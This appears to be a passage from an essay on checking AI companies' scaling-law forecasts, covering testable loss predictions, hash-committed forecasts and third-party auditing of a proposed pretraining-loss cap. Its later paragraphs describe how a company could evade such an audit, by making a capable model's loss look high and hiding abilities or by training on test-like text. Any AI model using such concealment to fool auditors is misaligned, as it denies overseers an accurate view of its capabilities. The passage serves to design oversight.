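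To make the claim testable, Pachocki could predict that by 31 December 2027 OpenAI will be able to reach a loss of 0.76 with a fiftieth of the compute it needed a year earlier. If methods normally become about four times as efficient each year, as tmychow assumed, a fiftyfold gain would be hard to mistake for ordinary progress. He would also need to give a probability. If he said 30%, one failure would not refute him, but a series of such forecasts would show whether his probabilities were any good.

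### When the laboratories hold the data

Most of these tests require figures that only the companies have. Outsiders can measure the loss of open models, as Ivanov did, but they need a lot of hardware. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on the machine he used. For the largest closed models, outsiders can't get the loss or the compute unless the company releases them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have now published losses by date, but outsiders also need the compute for each model to check the scaling law, and Raschka has asked for it. Relative compute figures would be enough, since the law describes how loss changes when compute grows by a given factor. The companies also don't have to use the same test text. Mowshowitz at first accepts figures that can be compared only within one model family, and testing the loss claim requires no wider comparison.

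Companies have an understandable reason not to publish forecasts, since a forecast for an unfinished model would reveal even more to competitors than past losses do. A company could keep its forecast secret and still prove its date by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. When the company later released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had not changed. The company could still hide a forecast that failed, unless it had promised in advance to release every one.

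An outside auditor could deal with that problem without making the figures public. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared data set for measuring all the leading companies' models. They are responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain losses until safety methods improve, and they note that he names nobody to judge compliance. A company under such a limit would gain by making a capable model's loss look high, so Larsen et al. want auditors to read the training algorithms and data, and to train the model further to bring out abilities the company may have hidden.

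A company that has forecast a low loss has the opposite motive. It could train on text that closely resembles the test, which would lower the loss without making the model better at much else. The auditor would have to look for both kinds of manipulation, and some cases would be hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues mention a company that changes its tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at once. Either change could have a legitimate purpose and still make the new loss hard to compare with the old curve, so the forecast should specify which changes would void it.

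When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an audit could have settled much of the argument over it. The auditor would have needed OpenAI's curve from small training runs, the final model's compute and loss, and permission to publish one sentence stating whether the loss was within the agreed range.
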